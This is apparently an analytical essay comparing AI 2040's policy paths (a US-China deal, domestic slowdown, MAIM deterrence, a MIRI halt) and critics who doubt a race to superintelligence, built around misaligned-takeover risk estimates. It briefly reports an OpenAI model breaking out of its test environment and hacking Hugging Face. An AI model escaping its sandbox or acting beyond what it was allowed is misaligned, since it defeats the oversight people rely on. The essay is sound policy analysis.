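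None of this explains why Larsen's figure for Plan D is twice Lifland's. Different expectations about timing may not explain it either, because they should have pushed Kokotajlo's and Larsen's figures the other way. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the next president takes office. Such an early date ought to favor Plan D, since nobody would have had time to choose anything else. Yet he gave Plan D 30 percent, while Larsen, whose median when the project began was 2030, gave it 50. The supplement calls its estimates rough best guesses and says that the case for Plan A does not depend on the specifics. The ranking is probably more informative than the exact numbers, and a gap of five or ten points between two paths means little.

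### Kokotajlo's revision

The summary of the July interview on 80,000 Hours gives the authors' odds for Plan A "or something like it" as 5 to 20 percent, compared with 3 to 15 percent in the supplement. The authors may have become more hopeful, but the looser wording also covers more outcomes, which should raise the probability.

The odds had changed more clearly by August 3, when Kokotajlo recorded an interview with Lawfare. The host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut Plan D from 30 to 20 percent after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. Earlier in the interview, he mentioned another encouraging event, a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for the government to be able to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed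 it. He said that until recently, Plan D was basically what the companies said they would do.

Plan D lost ten points and Plan A gained only three, so the other seven must have gone to other paths, plausibly C+. Kokotajlo said in the same interview that he regretted having nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China, because he now thinks serious domestic regulation is easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. If he is right, C+ could be a step toward Plan A as well as an alternative to it.

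These figures put Plan D only two points ahead of Plan A in Kokotajlo's estimates and leave 62 percent for everything else. Any other path he puts above 20 percent would now be his most likely one. It is therefore no longer safe to say that he considers a full-speed race the most likely path, although that was true in July. Only Kokotajlo revised his figures, and the published table does not seem to include the change. Hamamoto, who went back to the supplements in late October, still lists him at 30 percent.

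### How each path would turn out

The supplement also gives probabilities for what would happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. These are Lifland's medians, and he is "very much not confident" in the precise values. The second column gives the time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Time | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
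|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B | About 2 years (cyber) or 3 (physical) | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

The two sets of numbers are easy to confuse, especially for Plan D, the race, where Lifland's number is 25 percent in both. He thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the race happens and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that humans avoid a misaligned takeover. Hamamoto made this kind of mistake in the first version of his article, which gave 42 percent as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success. He later corrected the article to say that 42 percent was Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if governments adopt the plan.

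Plan D's poor prospects come partly from how little time it leaves for safety work. By the supplement's estimates, researchers would put in 200 person-years on safety under Plan D and a million under Plan A. But time can't be the whole explanation, because Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D, and Lifland still puts its chance of avoiding a takeover 15 percentage points higher. He may be assuming that a company willing to give up some of its lead would also take safety more seriously in other ways.

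Avoiding a takeover would not be enough for a good outcome. If a great future requires avoiding one, Lifland's numbers imply that only 40% of races in which humans survive and stay in control lead to a great future (10 of every 25), compared with about 58% of such attempts at Plan A (42 of every 72). Besides the concentration of power, the authors worry that under Plan D, China, Russia and other powers might start a war when they realize the United States is about to leave them behind.

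The authors disagree much more about these outcomes than about how likely the race is. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Greenblatt), though in July the two gave the race almost the same odds, 30 and 28 percent. Multiplying each author's odds of a full-speed race by his odds that it would end in a takeover gives a combined chance of 27 percent for Kokotajlo and about 13 percent for Greenblatt. Kokotajlo's August revision would lower his figure to 18 percent if he still thinks a race would be equally dangerous.

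They are just as divided about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Dean at about 50, Brendan Halstead (the sixth author) at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20. So Greenblatt thinks a modest slowdown would cut the risk by more than half, from 45 percent under Plan D, while Kokotajlo thinks most of the risk would remain. If Kokotajlo is right, getting Plan C instead of Plan D matters less than it would if Greenblatt is right, and a deal with China matters more.

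### Greenblatt's earlier version

The lettered plans are older than the scenario. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked five situations by the political will to deal with misalignment and the time this would allow for safety work. Plan A had strong international cooperation and about ten years for that work. In Plan B the US government secured one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company used its lead of two to nine months. Plan D had only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and little support from management, and in Plan E hardly anyone was trying to deal with misalignment.

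*AI 2040* kept most of Greenblatt's plan letters but changed their meaning. His levels describe how much anyone cares about safety, while the 2029 flowchart describes what the United States does about China. For example, his Plan B doesn't require sabotage, and he had no equivalent of Plan S. The supplement keeps part of his distinction in the 1 percent threshold between Plans D and E. A full-speed race with a token safety effort would be Plan E, so it isn't included in the 25 to 50 percent chance that *AI 2040* gives Plan D.

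In 2025 Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *AI 2040* gives each author's estimate of the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under its Plan A. These range from 70 to 81 percent, so Greenblatt's own estimate of the risk would now be at least 19 percent. He may have become more pessimistic, but the two plans also differ. The 2025 plan allowed ten years for safety work, while Lifland's median for the newer plan is about six years from automated coding to AI that could take over.

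In 2025 he advised concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. By July 2026 he had co-written a scenario recommending Plan A. He still thought Plan A was unlikely, but he argued in a comment quoted by thezvi that even a partial or badly executed version would be useful and could lead to a better one.

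## The case that competition will be restrained

The race could stop short of superintelligence if the United States and China made a deal, if Washington slowed its own companies, if each country feared sabotage by the other, or if governments halted frontier AI. Researchers have described each possibility in some detail, but mostly to argue that restraint would be good, which is not evidence that it will happen. In Axios' *First look*, for example, Kokotajlo defends the plan in *AI 2040* as worth recommending even to an audience that probably won't listen.

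### Making cheating visible

Even if both governments wanted to slow down, each would fear that the other was continuing in secret. Plan A tries to make such work so hard to hide that neither has to trust the other. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that this is possible because few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, Huawei and a handful of others design them, and companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China manufacture them. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check that they comply.

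They would also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers that can use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of them. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors could watch what the other was doing.

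Kokotajlo explained on Lawfare that there would be two kinds of data center. One kind would only run existing models for customers. Its work would stay private, but slow connections between its chips would make it very inefficient for training new models. The other kind would do all training and research and would publish everything it did except the finished models' weights.

Publication would make the rules easier to enforce. A monthly inspection leaves a company a month to cheat, and an inspector may mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that public logs, updated in real time, would let rival companies, foreign governments and outside scientists raise the alarm almost immediately. Publication would also weaken the motive to race, because a company that discovered a faster training method would have to share it with competitors.

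To assess the risk from the missing 1.5 percent, the AI Futures Project worked through a case in which China hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. It estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo argues that if so few chips could get there in only two years, the big companies must be just months away from superintelligence, and the present race is even more dangerous than it looks. This is a good argument against relying on the race, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold.

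The monitoring equipment is a bigger problem, because much of it doesn't exist yet. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment lists some of the core work as behind schedule or not started. He also argues that under the deal each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and believe that inspections weren't a cover for spying. The hardware is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes an engineering firm's pilot system, which checks a data center's computations by repeating them and runs on a single rack of Nvidia chips.

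Cruder methods are available sooner, but they require more cooperation from governments that distrust each other. Inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but only if governments let them in. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to check compliance, though he expects severe political resistance to inspecting AI in weapons.

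Even an honest government might be unable to prove that it is honest. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that smuggling may leave China unable to say where some of its own chips are. American negotiators would probably assume that China was hiding them. He therefore thinks Washington should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

### Whether both governments would sign, and for how long

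Kokotajlo doesn't think China's leaders would want the deal today. He told 80,000 Hours that they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and that they think time is on their side. He expects them to become interested if accidents make the danger more vivid, or if they realize that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives, which would make an enforced tie better than losing.

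The same advantage gives the United States a reason to refuse a deal, and Kokotajlo guesses that it is less likely than China to want one. He argues that Americans should want a deal even if they aren't worried about losing control of AI, because the winner of the race could become a dictator at home and frightened rivals might start a war. But a growing American lead would make China keener on a deal and the United States less keen, so an event that frightened both governments at once seems more likely to produce one.

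Kokotajlo's historical example is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Their governments coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were infiltrating the Manhattan Project, so rivals can work together closely without trusting each other. But the two countries became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the alliance did not long survive Germany's defeat.

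Some American opponents compare Plan A's chip controls to a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that Plan A would regulate chip factories and data centers much as the United States already regulates makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax. He says the Trump administration introduced several controls on chip buyers in January 2026 and hardly anyone noticed. He still doesn't expect Plan A to become politically possible before 2028 or 2029.

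A signed agreement could also collapse. Alexander cites two precedents. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran, by his count, barely lasted two years. Plan A needs an agreement that lasts eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. A deal as durable as the START treaties would last long enough, but one like the Iran agreement would be over by about 2031. The deal would also have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Friedman argues that inspections can show whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to keep complying once its leaders, its technology or the balance of power have changed.

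Advances in technology would weaken the deal over time even if politics didn't. As chips and algorithms improve, a model that now takes a city-sized data center to train may eventually need only the computers a university owns, which anyone could hide. But this isn't close to happening. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world.

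Because the deal can't last forever, Plan A proposes using the time for alignment research. Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. They would have huge numbers of AIs at that level do this research. If it succeeded before the deal broke down, nobody would need to race to an unsafe superintelligence, because a safe one would be available to everyone.

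If the deal broke down first, the next race could be faster than the one it interrupted, because the world would have kept building data centers. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research goes about three times faster with ten times the computing power. With 100 times the computing power, it would go about ten times faster, and getting from automated research to superintelligence would take roughly five weeks instead of a year.

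Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the harm from a failed deal depends on how dangerous the race was to begin with. Someone who thinks AI is almost certain to wipe out humanity has little to lose from a faster race. But someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, because they expect a shortage of computing power to prevent an intelligence explosion, has more to lose, since a failed deal could end that shortage.

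Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could disable the data centers that the other had built since the deal began. The chips in them might stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China could build its own in Canada, where the United States could easily seize them. Some critics expect Canadians to object, in which case Kokotajlo would look for another country. If the deal collapsed, losing the new data centers would return both sides to roughly the number of chips they had in 2029, though they would keep whatever they had learned since. The deal would end the race only if researchers solved alignment while it lasted. Otherwise it would postpone the race, and the later race would be worse unless the new data centers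 were destroyed.

### Slowing American companies first

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, a month after *AI 2040*, offers tentative ideas for domestic regulation that could begin without China and later grow into an international agreement. Four of the six *AI 2040* authors wrote it with a colleague in response to the petition by AI company employees.

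The simplest idea is a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training better models. A longer-lasting rule would reserve 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving the models. Companies would have to publish nearly all of their safety research, so any company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would be giving the results to competitors.

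The government could instead limit which models companies use to speed up their own research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit would have the most effect when progress was fastest, and little if AI did not speed up research much. Skeptics of the intelligence explosion might therefore accept it.

The authors would ideally like outside experts to estimate the danger each company creates and the law to cap it. Their example allows each company a 1 percent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies, the combined risk reaches about 40 percent after 17 months. They acknowledge that this limit is shockingly high, but they assume that racing at full speed would carry a 75 percent risk and that a stricter limit might let China take the lead.

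The proposal argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would slow too, because they depend heavily on American work. They copy public ideas, train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and may obtain secrets by spying. This is a reply to the standard objection that China would simply overtake the United States. The proposal puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. On those numbers, China alone would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the present pace.

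Racing might not protect the American lead over China. American companies can't yet stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models, so China could get superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If American companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might end up further ahead when it mattered. This is a serious reply to the objection that slowing down would let China catch up, but it depends on an untested estimate of how much Chinese companies could do on their own.

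Domestic regulation looks more achievable than a treaty. It needs only one government, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that large parts of the American public already want strict rules whatever other countries do. He would start with something milder than the 5 percent limit. He guesses that companies use about half their computing power for research and training, and that cutting that share to 20 percent would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent. The proposal gives no odds that the US government will adopt any of this.

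By their own account, domestic regulation could gain at most a year or so if China didn't follow. After that the United States could speed up again to stay ahead, but with most of its lead gone, the race would be closer than before. Regulation at home could end the race only by leading to restraint abroad. China might copy the American rules because it also wants AI development to be safe, or American experience might make a treaty easier to design. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US-Chinese dialogue on AI to prepare for such restraint by drawing up joint guidelines and ways to verify them. This preparation is useful even to a government that hasn't decided to slow down, so it is easier to imagine than a slowdown.

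### The threat of sabotage

Governments might also hold back out of fear, even without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or bombing its data centers. If every government knows this, none has much to gain by trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

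*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a situation that already exists, which supporters of Plan A don't claim about their plan. This view has some merit, because AI depends on huge data centers that can't move or hide, and a government that expected a rival to gain permanent control over it would have a strong motive to attack them. Kokotajlo also thinks it plausible that the United States and China would fire missiles at each other's data centers if a deal broke down and each feared the other was racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM could be stable but needs careful management, and it recommends agreeing on steps of escalation in advance, building data centers far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

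Longterm Wiki, an online reference, lists objections from critics at MIRI, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, including that governments couldn't see what their rivals were doing and wouldn't know where the red lines were. From outside, a data center automating AI research may look much like one answering customers' questions. A government might therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over a harmless project if it acts on suspicion.

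Political scientists disagree about how dangerous this uncertainty is. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long, confusing period before AGI, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI won't free any nuclear power from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence, and so less reason to race or attack. But it would also have to expect retaliation for an attack, which makes the threat to bomb data centers less believable.

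Even if deterrence worked, it would prevent only the final bid for dominance. Companies and governments could compete as hard as they liked up to that point, and they would have good reasons to hide their progress and protect their data centers. A country might make that bid anyway if it thought it could withstand sabotage. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent largely withstands it.

Supporters of MAIM also see it as a basis for cooperation and verification, and it looks more promising in that role. Thezvi notes that Plan A's arrangement for destroying data centers is a version of MAIM. Under Plan A, however, the governments would agree in advance on what they could destroy and how. The threat would then support a treaty, and neither side would have to guess the other's limits.

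### A halt

MIRI wants governments to stop the race before anyone reaches superintelligence. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher set out its position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Light-Touch", governments regulate little and companies carry on much as they do now. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. "Threat of Sabotage" involves deterrence much like that described by Hendrycks and his co-authors. Barnett and Scher favor "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them together. They think each of the other three carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, but that doesn't make a halt more likely than the others.

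An off switch has a political advantage over an immediate halt because a government can prepare one without believing the danger has arrived. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, similarly suggested that people who worry about AI and people who don't should agree in advance on events that would justify considering a slowdown or pause, such as unemployment above 25 percent. The skeptics could accept because they don't expect these events to happen. Thezvi likes the idea but asks who could make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since AI developers have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

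MIRI researchers later drafted an international agreement for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Governments would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using current AI systems. The researchers think this would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now, though they warn that new methods could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

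The MIRI draft agreement and Plan A both depend on finding the chips, but Plan A would have research published, while the MIRI agreement would ban the dangerous part. A ban addresses the problem that better algorithms make small, hidden computers more useful, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what a few researchers are working on in private. A secret project would also gain more under a halt than under Plan A, because its government could overtake countries that had stopped, while Plan A's legal projects would keep improving.

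*AI 2040* expresses sympathy for a halt but argues against it, partly because it would be unstable. Under Plan A, governments and voters would grow wealthier as AI improved, which would give them a reason to keep the agreement. Support for a halt would depend mainly on fear, which might fade during years when nothing went wrong.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks Plan A might lead to a halt. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he doubts that the plan would work as written, because people and AIs working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. But the attempt might also produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut everything down, which he thinks has a chance of working. This path to a halt is more believable than an agreement made today, because some of the governments' inspectors would already be inside the data centers when the evidence appeared.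 In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, leaders have often agreed to a shutdown without that preparation, but usually too late.

MIRI's draft would keep a halt in place only until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. That might take far longer than Plan A's eleven years, particularly if the ban also slowed the research needed to make superintelligence safe, so the agreement might have to outlast even the START treaties.

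## The case that a race to superintelligence is the wrong default

Plans to restrain the race depend on the assumption that it would otherwise reach superintelligence soon. Some critics reject that assumption, and others doubt that China is racing or that anybody could win. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, found *AI 2040* so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. He wrote that each side finds its own view so intuitive that it can hardly believe the other is serious. The blog's author admits that he has not yet found an argument that would persuade someone like Lee.

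### Adoption as the speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to the superintelligence forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month *AI 2027* came out. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Each step can go only so fast, and a better model removes only some of the delay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

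Narayanan and Kapoor therefore deny that a race would soon reach superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. They also doubt that it would end badly, because they think people can keep advanced AI under control without first solving alignment. They object less to the claim that companies will keep competing, though the guide suggests that the competition is changing. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 mainly to be easier to use, and was sending engineers to help customers such as John Deere fit AI into their work. A company that earns its money this way has less reason to risk everything on reaching superintelligence first. But it can still try to get there first while serving these customers, and *AI 2040* still describes the companies as racing to build AI that is smarter than humans in every way.

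Narayanan and Kapoor call their view the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, so it can't be compared with the 25 to 50 percent that *AI 2040* gives a full-speed race. They also don't write scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to answer the team's next question, about 2035 or 2045, because they think choices by people and institutions could lead to very different futures.

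The two groups agree on more than this suggests. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for Asterisk. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, only faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, all five expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They think that if AI takes over one part of AI research, other parts will hold the work up, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. If companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, all five agree that the results will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed.

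Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how anyone would reach strong AGI. *AI 2027* says a company could do it by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI would have to learn by being used in the real world and making mistakes there, which would limit the pace however good the AI was at improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

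Slow adoption is a much better objection to what the race forecast says happens after superintelligence than to what it says happens before. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can use its models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals or airlines to adopt them. Adoption matters more once the AIs have to build factories and robots, and Scott Alexander also has doubts about the scenario's speed at that stage. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, likewise finds the economic argument of *AI 2040* weak even if one accepts its account of the technology. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, say that economic growth would roughly double every year even under Plan A's slowdown.

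By November 2026, the normal-technology position had moved some way toward the forecasters on capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to test for it regularly. But they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and they criticize people on both sides of the safety debate for ignoring this. Many AI chief executives think superintelligence will overcome all obstacles. Kapoor and his colleagues are surprised that some of the industry's harshest critics, who put most of their effort into slowing AI down, think so too.

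They also criticize people who treat the obstacles as permanent. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they want to know whether the trials could go faster. Their forecast is therefore less fixed than it sounds, because a government that took their advice would remove some of the obstacles the forecast depends on.

#### What the 2026 results do to this view

The joint statement said that AI could beat the best humans on almost every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, even ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a perfect score by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra using a setup adapted for OpenAI's systems. The model scored 70 percent with the standard setup.

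Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they expected this. They think benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether an AI can do a job, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In the guide, they warned against treating disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their view, or a breakthrough the next day as evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means that hardly any announcement from an AI company could change their minds about adoption.

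The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss, because it measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. One of thezvi's readers, who works on deploying AI, argued in July that the best score, then 16 percent, showed how far AI was from doing real jobs. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41 percent. The reader's other argument still applies after the new score. He said that the projects in the index come neatly packaged, while most work involves liability, procurement, office politics and knowledge that nobody has written down, and he doubted that more intelligence would overcome these obstacles.

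Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a spectacular result on a checkable task. But when they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers outright. This is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than evidence about hospitals or airlines, because if AI can run experiments but can't identify which ones are worth running, human researchers remain the bottleneck. One round of rejected papers can't show how long that will last, and Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the test as models improve.

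Narayanan and Kapoor did make some predictions that capability results could refute. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution had never selected humans for winning forecasting contests, so there was no reason to think they were near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that huge amounts of calculation don't help with forecasting as they do with chess.

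There is already some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. In the June 2026 study *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't obviously against anyone's interests, so the study doesn't quite test the prediction, but it does make it harder to believe that trained humans are close to the limit of how persuasive anyone or anything can be.

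The year's results have weakened the claim that AI will stay worse than experts at most mental work much more than the claim that society will absorb it slowly. This is a problem for the normal-technology view because the race forecast depends mainly on the first claim. Vitalik Buterin, as quoted by thezvi, would side with the critics of *AI 2040* if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the position of *AI 2040* if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he has no idea which is true.

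### Whether China is in the race

Other critics deny that the United States and China are racing toward the same thing. *Transformer*'s "How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race" traces American fears to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles noticed immediately, but *Transformer* argues that the story they went on to tell may rest on basic misconceptions about what China wants from AI. The 2017 plan is poor evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, since it came out five years before ChatGPT and leading in AI can mean anything from factory robots to facial recognition.

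Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places Chinese AI in a long history of the state treating science as a main means of development. He begins with a Beijing subway station that opened in 1984, early in Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Its murals show ancient astronomy, papermaking, printing, the compass and gunpowder, where an earlier generation would have put revolutionary propaganda. A government with this outlook would value AI chiefly for what it adds to industry and state power. It might care more about getting good models into factories and ministries than about having the best model in the world.

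That could still be a way of competing with the United States, and perhaps a more effective one. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow part of their framework from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about how the spread of technology through an economy shapes competition between countries. If AI is a normal technology, the country that uses it most widely should gain more than the country that invents it.

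Rapley (2026) wrote *America and China are stuck in different AI races* the day before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September to discuss AI security. He imagined that if Trump asked Xi to slow down, Xi might reply that if Americans are worried their AI is getting out of control, they should do something about it. A Chinese government that thought this way wouldn't be racing to superintelligence, but it wouldn't see much need for a treaty either, because it would regard runaway AI as an American problem.

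Beijing may be less relaxed than that. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Kokotajlo had guessed in July that China's leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously, so the essay is some evidence that he was wrong or that opinion is shifting. It also counts against the claim that China thinks of AI only as an industrial tool. But fear of an intelligence explosion is a reason to worry about losing the race as well as a reason to stay out of it, and an essay, even in such an authoritative journal, doesn't decide what Chinese companies may build.

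Forecasters who expect a race can accept much of this without changing their forecast. Max Harms already expects China to be comfortable following closely behind. American companies would still be racing one another, and Plan D doesn't require China to race. A follower also puts pressure on the leader, whatever its motives. If Chinese companies are four to eight months behind, as the AI Futures Project estimated in August, an American president considering a one-year pause has to worry about being overtaken.

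The size of that gap doesn't show what China intends. Chinese companies could be that far behind because they are content to copy, or because export controls have kept them from buying enough chips to do better. A country that wants to race but can't get the chips would probably also focus on industrial uses, where smaller models are often good enough. Better evidence would be how China divides its computing power between serving customers and automating AI research, and especially whether that split changes once it has more chips.

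If China is only following, the United States may be racing alone. Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* remarks that such a race is easy to win, but warns that the United States could create the rival it says it fears. A follower that relies on American research would also slow down when America did, and the AI Futures Project's proposals for domestic regulation depend on this.

### Winning, and then what

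Even if both countries are racing, it isn't clear what the winner gets. An article in Lawfare contrasts AI, which has no clear endpoint, with the space race, which ended when somebody planted a flag on the Moon. Weapons developed in one country have usually spread quickly to others able to build them, and according to the article, AI is likely to spread even faster because digital technology is relatively easy to copy. Chang Che similarly argues in the New Yorker article *There Is No A.I. "Race"* (2026) that the first to innovate rarely wins.

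Even Alexander, who thinks superintelligence would be a race, agrees that most ordinary technologies aren't. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison may have won that race, and he got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander was answering people who oppose delaying AI because China might win, and his argument is explicitly about a world in which AI matters no more than electricity, cars or computers.

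Gwern goes further and supposes that America does win, reaching AGI a year or two before China. America could then use its lead to stop China from catching up, or it could let China catch up, in which case it is unclear what the race was for. He thinks people who recommend racing should say plainly which they intend.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) puts similar questions to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who argues that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. He also asks why, if AI becomes so powerful that none of those things matter, we should assume that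 the United States will still control it.

Forecasters who model a race to superintelligence mostly expect that no country would win it. In *AI 2027*, the United States wins only in the slowdown ending. So a country could win the race if it solved alignment along the way and was willing to rule everyone else, but this is unlikely.

None of this makes a race much less likely. Governments have run arms races that left them no safer, usually because each believed that falling behind would be worse. The objection would lower the odds only if decision-makers accepted it, and it is harder for one government to act alone on the belief that nobody can win than on the belief that the danger is exaggerated.

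The argument is weakest on how fast AI spreads, because whether a short lead is trivial or decisive depends on whether an intelligence explosion happens. At the ordinary pace of research, a six-month lead hardly matters, since the rival will soon have whatever the leader has today. During an intelligence explosion, the same six months could be worth years of research. Chinese companies have kept within months of American ones in 2026, which supports the *Lawfare* article, but research was still moving at something much closer to its ordinary speed.

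### Trouble at home first

Richard Ngo thinks governments will become frightened of AI for domestic reasons long before they reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project paid him as a part-time consultant to criticize drafts of *AI 2040* and asked him to publish his remaining objections. He did so on launch day in an essay, *Selective Optimism*.

Ngo expects serious political disruption in both countries. In the United States, Republicans remember years of censorship on social media and fear that AI will be used the same way, while Democrats worry about the power of men like Elon Musk and Alex Karp, the head of Palantir. Both fears will grow as AI becomes more capable and particular companies become associated with particular parties. China's leaders worry more about controlling their population. AI helps them with surveillance and censorship, but it could also give ordinary people new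 ways to express discontent. Ngo thinks Chinese leaders care more about stability than American ones do and are better at planning for it, so they will probably want to move carefully.

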